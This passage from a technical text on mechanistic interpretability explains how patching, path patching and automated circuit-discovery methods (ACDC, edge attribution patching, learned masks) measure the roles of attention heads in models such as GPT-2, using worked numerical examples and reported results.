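### Which branches the corrupted input reveals

Even when a head's branches don't cancel, a patch measures only some of them. Patching changes the head's output by $\delta = h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)$, so a later component with input matrix $W_R$ receives a change of $W_R\,\delta$, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. If the property that this component uses is the same in both inputs, $W_R\,\delta$ is close to zero, and the branch to that component adds almost nothing to the score, even if it contributes a lot in the unpatched model.

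Which heads patching detects depends heavily on which names are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name and used the logit difference as the metric, they detected seven of 13 known IOI heads, including only one of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, they found all three name movers with almost every combination of method and metric.

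Wang and colleagues used the same principle to separate the S-inhibition heads' name and position signals. They replaced the output of all four heads with values from differently altered sentences:

| Source of the S-inhibition output | What differs from the clean sentence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, John gave" (clean) | nothing | 3.55 |
| "When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave" | repeated name | 2.45 |
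| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | position of the repeated name | −0.99 |
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | both | −3.16 |

An investigator using only the first alteration would conclude that these heads account for about 1.1 of the logit difference, but changing the position alone moves the difference by more than 4.5. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) observes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments on multiple-choice questions use two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

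In an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the corrupted input makes the measured effect of two heads nearly disappear. They gave GPT-2 short prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger one. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a second input, which either contained a different number or had noise added to the original number's embedding. Without any replacement, the probability that the next token was a number was 88.1%.

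| Heads replaced | Output from noisy input | Output from another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping one number for another leaves that fact unchanged, so a branch that carries it would receive nearly the same signal as before. When all the heads were replaced using this swap, the probability of a number stayed at 88.1%, but the KL divergence from the original output was 3.1, higher than the 2.3 under noise. The swap therefore strongly changed which number the model predicted.

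The swap is better for studying how the model picks the next number, because it excludes heads that only detect numbers. It would hide the heads of interest in a study of why the model predicts a number at all. The noisy input reveals an effect, but some of the drop may come from the unnatural embedding rather than the missing information. Putting an ordinary word before the hyphen would be a cleaner test.

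## Measuring one path at a time by path patching

**Path patching** changes what a head sends to one chosen reader while every other reader still receives the head's clean output. This lets it separate the opposing branches of heads 0.1 and 3.0 in the IOI circuit, which a total effect can't do. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to map the IOI circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths.

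### The four runs

Suppose an investigator wants to know how much head 7.9 affects the answer through the query of name mover 9.9. The clean input is the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted input is one of Wang and colleagues' sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the corrupted input and cache every head's output.
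2. Run the clean input, cache every head's output and note the logit difference.
3. Run the clean input again, but overwrite head 7.9's output with its corrupted value. Hold all other heads at their clean outputs. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the clean input once more and overwrite only head 9.9's query with the recorded one. Let everything after it compute as usual and note the new logit difference.

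The effect is how much the logit difference changes between the second run and the fourth. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of inputs.

| Component | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|
| Sender (7.9) | corrupted output | clean output |
| Reader (9.9) | query recorded, output held at its clean value | recorded query, output recomputed |
| Other heads | held at clean outputs | recomputed |
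| MLPs and layer normalisation | recomputed | recomputed |

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks indirect routes. Otherwise head 7.9 could also change head 8.6, another S-inhibition head, and the recorded query would reflect the influence of both.

The fourth run has no such restriction, so head 9.9's new output reaches the logits directly and can also change later heads that read it. The score covers every path that uses the edge from 7.9 to 9.9, so this form of path patching measures an edge, despite its name.

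The reader can be a single query, key or value, or a group of them. For example, Wang and colleagues patched the queries of all three name movers together. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, they used the final residual stream as the reader. They also found that no head had a significant direct effect through the queries of the S-inhibition heads or of the induction heads.

Freezing the other heads also hides some real influences. Late heads in the IOI circuit affect one another, and the third run leaves out these interactions. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs in the ordinary way when measuring their name and position signals, and let all later components respond.

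### What counts as a direct connection

Because the MLPs recompute in the third run, a "direct" connection between two heads includes every route through the MLPs between them. A route can pass through or skip each MLP, so $k$ MLPs give $2^k$ routes. Two MLPs lie between head 7.9 and head 9.9, which gives four routes, and seven lie between head 0.1 and head 7.3, which gives 128.

Freezing the MLPs as well can change the measured effect considerably. Suppose a head writes 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and an MLP reads this value and writes −0.5 times as much. A later reader receives $2 - 1 = 1$ on the clean input. If the MLP recomputes after the patch, the reader receives 0, a change of 1. If the MLP keeps its clean output of −1, the reader receives −1, a change of 2. The change of 1 includes every route from the head to the reader that avoids other heads, while the change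 of 2 includes only what the head sends directly along the residual stream.

Researchers use both conventions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes freezing every component outside the tested path. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes nothing between sender and reader. Its scores therefore include effects that pass through other heads, and the paper notes that they do not establish direct communication between two heads.

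*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which studies how language models refuse requests, suggests that much of an effect can pass through MLPs. Patching earlier attention outputs changed the evidence for refusal at the end of the model. Restoring the later MLPs' clean outputs then removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of this change, depending on the configuration. Restoring later attention outputs at matched sites removed less, and in one configuration it enlarged the change by 34.6%. An edge's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the investigator states how the experiment handled the MLPs.

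### Giving each reader its own copy

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching in a more general way, which starts from the computational graph. Take a diamond of four nodes in which A feeds B and C, and B and C both feed D. Changing A changes both branches. To separate them, copy A so that one copy, with the value $a_1$, feeds only B, and the other, with the value $a_2$, feeds only C:

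$$D\big(B(a),\,C(a)\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad D\big(B(a_1),\,C(a_2)\big)$$

When both copies hold the same value, the new graph gives the same output as the old one. Putting the corrupted value only in $a_1$ changes the path through B and leaves the path through C clean.

In a larger graph, the copies must include everything upstream of the node. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues repeat the copying wherever a node has several readers, until the graph is a tree, and they call this operation Treeify. Their example is a two-layer network with skip connections, in which the first layer computes $f_0(x)$, adds it to $x$ and passes the sum to the second layer $f_1$. The whole network computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$, and after copying it becomes

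$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each of the four copies of the input belongs to exactly one path. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, an investigator corrupts only $x_3$.

With this construction, an investigator can test a claim that only a certain set of paths $P$ matters. Copies on the paths in $P$ receive the clean input $x$, and all other copies receive the corrupted input $\tilde{x}$. If the other paths are unimportant, the output $M_P(x, \tilde{x})$ should match the original output $M(x)$. With $\delta$ as a measure of the difference between two outputs, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define

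$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(M(x),\, M_P(x, \tilde{x})\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(M(x),\, M(\tilde{x})\big)\big]}$$

A set that contains every path scores 100% and an empty set scores 0%. A misleading set can score below zero if corrupting only some of the paths disturbs the output more than corrupting all of them.

All the unimportant copies receive the same corrupted input. If a later component averages the outputs of three components that compute the same function, a shared input gives it a value that the model could produce on ordinary text, whereas three different inputs would give it a blend that may never have occurred in the model. Sharing also saves much computation, because the software can reuse intermediate results instead of evaluating trillions of copies.

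Because the paths share an input, corrupting either of two paths alone can also change the output even though corrupting both barely does. For example, this happens if $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$ on the inputs under study, because the path through $f_0$ and the skip connection around it then nearly cancel.

Copying also makes it possible to test one complete path instead of all the paths that share an edge. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, calculate this without building the tree. For a path from node $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the output, they compute only the change that each node passes to the next:

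$$\Delta_a = f_a(\tilde{x}_a) - f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

Here $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the nodes' clean inputs. The investigator adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and computes the logits. No other path receives these changes.

### The link to path-specific effects

The idea comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the effect that one variable has on another through chosen paths only. One of its examples is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots, so its direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions, like the two branches of heads 0.1 and 3.0.

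Holding the number of pregnancies constant isolates the direct effect. There is no variable to hold constant that would isolate the indirect one, because nothing lies between the pill and the clots on the direct path. Pearl's solution is to change what each variable reads. If $g$ is the set of selected edges, node $i$ computes

$$f_i\big(\text{pa}_i(g),\; \text{pa}_i^{*}(\bar{g})\big)$$

where $\text{pa}_i(g)$ are its inputs along selected edges and $\text{pa}_i^{*}(\bar{g})$ are its inputs along all other edges, fixed at their reference values. In the diamond, the effect through B comes from letting B read the new value of A while C still reads the old one. Copying A does the same thing.

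Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their intervention is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. The labels are reversed, since Pearl selects the paths that change, while they call the unchanged paths important. Their version can also make finer distinctions. For example, D in the diamond might feed two more nodes, E and F. Selecting the edges for the paths A–B–D–E and A–C–D–F would then also select A–B–D–F and A–C–D–E, whereas the copied tree keeps all four paths separate.

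Path-specific effects are often impossible to estimate in people, because an investigator would have to know how the same patient would respond both with and without treatment. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* derives conditions under which controlled experiments are enough to estimate them. Neural networks do not have this problem, because anyone with access to a network's weights can rerun the same input with any internal value changed.

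### Why path effects need not add up

Suppose that in the diamond, $B = 2A$, $C = A$, and the output is $D = B + C + BC$. The value of $A$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

| A as read by B | A as read by C | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting A everywhere lowers the output from 5 to 0, so the total effect is 5. Corrupting only the path through B lowers the output by 4, and corrupting only the path through C lowers it by 3, which add up to 7. If the investigator instead starts from the corrupted run and restores one path at a time, restoring the path through B raises the output by 2 and restoring the path through C raises it by 1, which add up to only 3.

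The difference comes from the interaction term $BC$, which equals 2 on the clean input. Corrupting either path removes the whole term, so the two noising effects together include it twice. Restoring only one path leaves the other factor at zero, so neither denoising effect includes it.

Adding one measurement of each kind gives the right total. Corrupting the path through B lowers the output by 4, to 1, which is what the path through C contributes on its own. Corrupting the path through C instead lowers the output by 3, to 2, which is what the path through B contributes on its own. Pearl proved this relation for direct and indirect effects in general. In a linear model, a path's effect is the same whether the other path is clean or corrupted, so adding two measurements of the same kind also gives the right total.

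Interactions like this are common in attention heads, which multiply an attention weight by a value. If B affects where a head attends and C affects what it copies, corrupting either can remove the result of both. This kind of double counting may be why Adhikari's accuracy drops added up to more than 100%.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, propose a score that always adds up. They move the input gradually from the corrupted value to the clean one and accumulate each path's share of the change in the output. In the diamond, the output is $2a_1 + a_2 + 2a_1a_2$, and both copies of A rise together from 0 to 1. The scores are

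$$\text{through B: } \int_0^1 (2 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{through C: } \int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2$$

They sum to 5 because each path receives half of the interaction. In this example, they also equal the paths' Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a path's effect over every combination of clean and corrupted states of the other paths, which here gives $(4+2)/2 = 3$ and $(3+1)/2 = 2$. With $k$ paths, each path has $2^{k-1}$ such combinations, so calculating Shapley values directly soon becomes impractical.

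Liu and colleagues tested their score on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took the 100 strongest paths through one neuron and measured each path's patching effect under 3,001 different settings of the other neurons in its layer. Their score stayed close to the ordinary patching effect, and the difference between them was much smaller than the patching effect's variation between settings often was. This network had no attention heads, so the agreement may not carry over to transformers.

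Scores that add up are convenient for dividing credit, but they hide the interaction between paths. A model with the output $3a_1 + 2a_2$ would also give scores of 3 and 2, even though its paths work independently. Noising and denoising each path separately distinguishes the two models. The sign of the gap between the noising and denoising effects is a first indication of whether the paths need each other or can replace each other.

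### Testing the standard account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used their method to test how much of induction heads' behavior the standard account explains. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer on web text. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

Suppose a text contains "I missed you so bad" and later repeats "I missed you so". The model now predicts "bad". According to the standard account, the induction heads need only three things:

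- Their values need the token "bad", straight from its embedding.
- Their queries need the second "so", straight from its embedding.
- Their keys at "bad" need the output of head 0.0, which records that "so" came before.

To test each claim, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept the necessary paths clean and ran all the other paths into that input on a different, randomly chosen text. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts and measured the absolute change in the model's loss at every token. Corrupting every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and they used this as the zero point.

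| Input restricted to the standard account | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% |
| Queries | 48.7% |
| Keys | 53.3% |
| All three together | 28.2% |

Tested separately, the three claims each leave between a third and a half of the effect unexplained, and tested together they leave more than 70%. The separate shares add up to 134%, so the separate effects again exceed the combined one. This doesn't prove that the paths interact. Absolute changes in loss can't offset each other, so their sum could exceed the combined change even without an interaction.

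Some of the missing paths ran through first-layer heads that attend to their own position. Such a head writes a transformed copy of the current token, and an induction head can read the token from this copy as well as from the embedding. Adding these paths raised the proportion explained to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries. This result agrees with experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which the first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads mainly affected what the induction heads copied.

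For the keys, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed all eight first-layer heads but only the token immediately before "bad". This brought the score to just 55.8%, which suggested that earlier tokens mattered too. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but others, particularly head 0.6, spread their attention over several recent ones. An induction head can use this information to match a phrase such as "missed you so" instead of the single word "so". Allowing a three-token window for both queries and keys raised their joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%.

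To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for tokens on which the restricted model did worse than the original. Many were words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. They concluded that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they call parroting. It attends to earlier words that tend to recur, whether or not the words before them match the current word. This requires the head's keys to contain the word itself, while in the standard account they contain only the word before it.

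| Paths added to the account | Proportion explained, all inputs together |
|---|---|
| None (standard account) | 28.2% |
| First-layer heads that read the relevant token | 48.6% |
| A window of three recent tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| The word itself in the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The gain in the last row comes from parroting, a separate behaviour of the same head, so it is not evidence about induction. The test covered all tokens, including many where induction doesn't help, so 28.2% probably understates how well the standard account describes induction. A separate comparison, which did not yet include the parroting paths, tested the account on selected tokens. The account left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, compared with 54% on tokens where copying any earlier word helps.

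The first two refinements concern induction and show that the standard account omits several branches into the same heads. The final account still leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained.

### Working backwards from the output

Path patching takes a lot of compute because the number of edges grows quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Counting the reader's query, key and value separately, and adding each head's connection to the output, gives 28,656 edges. All the edges can share the first two runs, but each needs its own third and fourth runs, so testing every edge on one pair of prompts would take about 57,000 runs.

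Wang and colleagues avoided most of this work by starting at the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and worked back the same way to the induction and previous-token heads. Merullo and colleagues followed the same order in GPT-2 medium. If each step tests every earlier head against a whole group of readers at once, the IOI search needs roughly 700 tests instead of 28,656.

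The disadvantage is that mistakes carry over to later steps. If the investigator overlooks a reader, the search never examines the heads that affect the output only through that reader. Patching a group of readers together can also hide a head that helps one of them and harms another.

Automated methods, including ACDC, use the same backward order. Barez and colleagues describe ACDC as path patching applied repeatedly to single edges. Brunello and colleagues apply the order to whole paths. They begin at the output, add one earlier component at a time, and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. On the IOI task, the paths they found included 97.5% of the components in the reference circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

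Their search assumes that a longer path can't matter more than the partial path it extends. This assumption fails if two earlier branches cancel, because the partial path then has little net effect and the search stops before it reaches either branch. The method also did much worse on Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers. On a benchmark where 0 means a circuit behaves like the full model, its circuits scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen-2.5, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect the search found too few edges in the larger model.

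It takes less computation to rank heads by their individual effects and add them to the hypothesis one at a time. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for the prompts about an organization's estimates, keeping paths through only two heads of GPT-2 small explained 72.8% of the effect, and eight heads explained 98.0%. This method identifies important heads but does not show how they connect.

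### Accelerated path patching

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation path patching needs by discarding unpromising heads before the search begins. Its method, Accelerated Path Patching, first scores heads with a pruning algorithm, normally used to make models smaller. The algorithm combines the size of a head's weights with the size of its activations and needs only a few runs.

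This score can discard heads that matter only for the task at hand, so Andersen and colleagues add a contrastive version. It replaces the activations with the difference between clean and corrupted activations:

$$\text{score} = |W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2$$

A head that responds to the repeated name in an IOI sentence gets a high contrastive score. A previous-token head may get a low one, because it attends to the preceding token on both inputs. Andersen and colleagues therefore keep every head that either version selects, then run automated path patching on them, working backwards from the output.

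Andersen and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in two GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. Pruning removed an average of 56% of the heads before path patching began. They report a speed-up of 59.63% to 93.27%, and the search needed between 2.45 and 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations. The resulting circuits restored an average of 70.42% of the original logit difference, compared with 76.00% for circuits from ordinary path patching.

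The losses varied widely between models. On the IOI task, the results for three of them were:

| Model | Path patching: heads | Logit difference restored | Accelerated: heads | Logit difference restored | Original heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 96.95% | 19 | 82.47% | 85.71% |
| GPT-2 large | 193 | 92.60% | 92 | 68.33% | 47.66% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 76.33% | 36 | 76.26% | 56.45% |

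In GPT-2 large, much of the loss occurred during pruning, which kept only about 53% of the heads that ordinary path patching finds. The later search can't recover pruned heads. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accelerated method produced a circuit that performed equally well with little more than half as many heads, so the larger circuit must have contained heads the task didn't need.

Both methods depend on thresholds for including a head, so neither gives a single definitive circuit. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Andersen and colleagues ran ordinary path patching with 16 combinations of thresholds. The strictest gave 13 heads that restored 27% of the logit difference, and the most permissive gave 115 heads that restored 114%. Andersen and colleagues also left out the MLPs, so the circuits from either method are unlikely to suit tasks such as recalling facts, which rely heavily on those layers.

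## Searching for edges automatically

Wang and colleagues worked backwards through GPT-2 small by hand, deciding at each step which heads to follow. This is too slow for models with many more heads, or for studying dozens of behaviours. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then choose the units of the graph, and finally patch repeatedly to remove the edges that don't matter. Automated methods do only the third step, so their results still depend on the choices made in the first two.

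### How many edges there are

The writers in GPT-2 small are the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A head in layer $\ell$ can read from the embedding and from the 13 components of each earlier layer, and its query, key and value each have their own edge from every one of these writers. An MLP can also read the 12 heads in its own layer, and the output reads all 157 writers. The total is

$$\underbrace{36\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(1+13\ell)}_{\text{into heads: } 31{,}320} + \underbrace{\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(13+13\ell)}_{\text{into MLPs: } 1{,}014} + \underbrace{157}_{\text{into output}} = 32{,}491$$

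The count of 28,656 edges in the previous section left out the embedding and the MLPs. With two runs per edge, path patching the full graph would take about 65,000 runs for one pair of prompts.

The number of edges depends more on heads and layers than on parameters. Pythia 1B has more parameters than Pythia 410M but fewer heads and layers, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports about 10,000 edges for Pythia 1B, compared with 81,000 for Pythia 410M. Even a small model can have many edges. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, count 179,749 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

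Researchers can test every edge once, though this takes a lot of compute, but they can't test every circuit, because any subset of the edges could be the circuit and GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available shortcuts into greedy search, gradient estimates and learned masks, all of which can miss interchangeable paths when they rely on noising.

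### Greedy pruning: ACDC

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole graph and removes one edge at a time:

1. Run the corrupted input and cache every activation. Set the current subgraph $H$ equal to the full graph $G$.
2. Sort the components from the output back to the embedding.
3. For each component $v$ and each writer $w$ that feeds it, cut the edge by giving $v$ the corrupted value of $w$. Edges cut earlier stay corrupted.
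4. Run the model, and make the cut permanent if it increases the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold $\tau$:

$$D_{KL}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{KL}\big(G \,\|\, H\big) < \tau$$

The search needs a separate run for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. It tests each edge only once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this growth by describing it as exponential.

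The diamond from the previous section shows how the greedy rule behaves. The diamond's output, $D = B + C + BC$ with $B = 2A$ and $C = A$, is 5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The error is the output's distance from 5, and $\tau = 3.5$.

| Edge tested | Error before the cut | Error after the cut | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to D | 0 | 4 | keep |
| C to D | 0 | 3 | cut |
| A to C | 3 | 3 | cut |
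| A to B | 3 | 5 | cut |

The only remaining edge carries a corrupted value, so the "circuit" outputs 0. Each cut changed the output by less than 3.5, but together the cuts changed it by 5, because the threshold limits the change per step and not the total. With $\tau = 2.5$, the search would have kept all four edges.

Real searches are similarly sensitive. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered the hand-mapped IOI edges across a range of thresholds. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference circuit and 0.5 for guessing. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, the AUC was 0.869. It fell to 0.589 with the logit difference instead, and to 0.539 when they kept KL divergence but replaced activations with zeros. Yet on two tiny transformers that implemented a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the exact circuit at every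 threshold with zeros and did poorly with corrupted activations. In one case, even the order in which ACDC tested a component's writers affected the result.

The metric also affects which heads the search keeps. Removing a negative name mover head raises the logit difference, so a search for edges that keep the logit difference high will discard that head. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds. On the year-range task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all among the 262 in the circuit found by hand.

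### Gradient estimates: edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues avoid the separate runs by estimating all the effects at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), assumes that the metric $L$ changes along a straight line as an edge goes from its clean to its corrupted value. For an edge from writer $u$ to reader $v$, the estimated change is

$$\Delta_{u \to v} = \big(u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

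where $\text{in}_v$ is the reader's input on the clean run. The first factor is how much the writer's output changes, and the second is how strongly the metric responds to a small change in what the reader receives. Because the residual stream is a sum, the reader responds in the same way whichever writer caused the change. GPT-2 small has 445 reader inputs and 157 writers, so the software needs only 445 gradients and 157 differences to score all 32,491 edges.

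This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Zhang and Wang ran EAP on GPT-2 small with 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU. The investigator then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. A binary search can choose $k$ by running about 15 candidate circuits, but it assumes that adding edges always improves the circuit, which can be false when there are negative heads.

EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean run, the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero. Anyone comparing EAP with ACDC therefore has to change the metric for one of them or accept that the two searches optimise different things.

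Gradients also fail where a component is saturated. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens and gives one a weight of 0.99. The slope of the softmax there is $0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01, so EAP predicts almost no effect from changing the attention score. A full patch could still move the attention to the other token.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted input $x^*$ and the clean input $x$. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, write the score as

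$$(u - u^*)^\top \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m\big(x^* + \tfrac{i}{T}(x - x^*)\big)}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the metric and the derivative is with respect to the reader's input. They use $T = 10$, so the method needs ten gradient calculations instead of one, however many edges the graph has.

In the diamond, EAP gives an absolute score of 4 for the edge from A to B and 3 for the edge from A to C, which equal the noising effects measured with path patching. EAP-IG gives 3.1 and 2.1 with ten steps and approaches 3 and 2, the values of Liu and colleagues' score, as the number of steps grows. Both scores divide the interaction between the branches, so EAP-IG isn't simply a more accurate version of EAP. Zhang and Wang also note that EAP-IG does not measure an edge's effect in isolation.

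### Learned masks: Edge Pruning

The third approach gives every edge a mask value $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 and trains all the values together while the model's weights stay fixed. A value of 1 passes on the writer's current output $u$, and a value of 0 passes on its corrupted output $\tilde{u}$:

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[z_{uv}\, u + (1 - z_{uv})\, \tilde{u}\big]$$

Training looks for a mask that keeps the output close to the full model's while using few edges. In its simplest form, the objective is

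$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_G \,\|\, p_z)\big] + \lambda \sum_{u,v} z_{uv}$$

where $p_G$ and $p_z$ are the output distributions of the full and masked models. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 at the end turns the mask into a subgraph.

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) applies this idea to edges. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes it as recovering circuits more faithfully but requiring changes to the architecture and extra memory. An ordinary transformer can store the residual stream as one running sum, but with a mask on every edge, each reader needs its own weighted sum of all earlier outputs. In GPT-2 small, this means 445 different input vectors per token instead of 25. The running time depends on the number of training steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward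 pass.

In the diamond, the edges from A to B and from A to C can be given masks $z_1$ and $z_2$, trained to minimise the error plus $\lambda(z_1 + z_2)$. This objective equals $2\lambda$ with both edges kept, $5$ with both cut, and $3 + \lambda$ or $4 + \lambda$ with only one kept. Keeping both is therefore best up to $\lambda = 2.5$, since the objective includes the error from cutting both edges together, which ACDC's threshold missed. Training may still fail to find this solution. At $\lambda = 2.4$, both edges stay on if they start on, but they also stay off if they start off, because adding an edge reduces the error by more than $\lambda$ only when the other edge is already on.

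An earlier method, Subnetwork Probing, learns masks for whole components. Conmy and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.823 for it on the IOI task, slightly below ACDC. They also applied the methods to a "reset" network that could no longer do induction. Subnetwork Probing could still partly fit that network, which suggests that a flexible mask can find circuits that don't exist. Running the same search on a network without the behaviour is a useful control for any learned mask.

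### What an edge score separates at a branch point

All three approaches can distinguish a head's readers. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that ACDC replaces the activation on one connection and leaves the others unchanged. In the earlier example, a head contributed +3.0 through reader A and −2.5 through reader B, so the score for the whole head was only 0.5, whereas separate edge scores would show both contributions.

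The gradient at a writer's output is the sum of the gradients from all its readers, so the gradient scores of a head's outgoing edges always add up to the head's own gradient score. The edges' real effects need not add up, as the diamond showed, so this sum can differ from the head's total effect.

An edge score combines every path that uses the edge. Suppose reader A's +3.0 consists of +5.0 along a direct path to the output and −2.0 through another head. The edge into A scores 3.0, which doesn't show the second split. Scores for the edges out of A would show it, but they combine the contributions of every writer that feeds A. In the fully connected version of the IOI circuit, 35 edges make up 72 paths, and 35 scores generally can't determine 72 effects. Testing a particular path still requires path patching or a path-level search such as the one by Brunello and colleagues.

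Most edge scores also combine token positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* follows the usual practice of making one decision per edge for all positions, despite the risk that opposite effects at different positions cancel. Keeping the 14 positions of the IOI example separate would increase the number of edges to about 455,000, and ACDC would need a run for each. EAP and EAP-IG already compute a dot product at every position before summing, so position-aware scores require almost no extra computation. Averaging these scores over prompts is difficult because the second "John" isn't always the same number of tokens from the start. Investigators need either prompts whose tokens line up or labels for the tokens that play the same role.

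### Where gradient estimates go wrong

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the effects of real patches in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large. In the outliers they examined, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the edge moved towards its corrupted value, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overshoots.

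Layer normalisation was a plausible cause, because it divides each vector by its own size. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 small. They replaced the division with a fixed scale, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each change. They then compared attribution patching with real patching on 480 IOI prompts. Their control was a model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

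Removing layer normalisation did not improve the estimates. Accuracy changed by an average of −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, where a positive change would mean smaller errors. The removal did make the direct contributions to the logits exact, whereas the usual approximation was off by 49% in the original model. Baroni and colleagues patched the whole residual stream rather than single edges, and estimates for single edges might improve more. Still, layer normalisation is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, given this result.

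Zhang and Wang looked for the cause in the curvature of the metric. If patching changes a component's activation $a$ by $\delta$, the metric $M$ changes by

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. Attribution patching uses only the first term. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%. Most of the error therefore arises in the later layers' response to the patch.

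### The second-order correction

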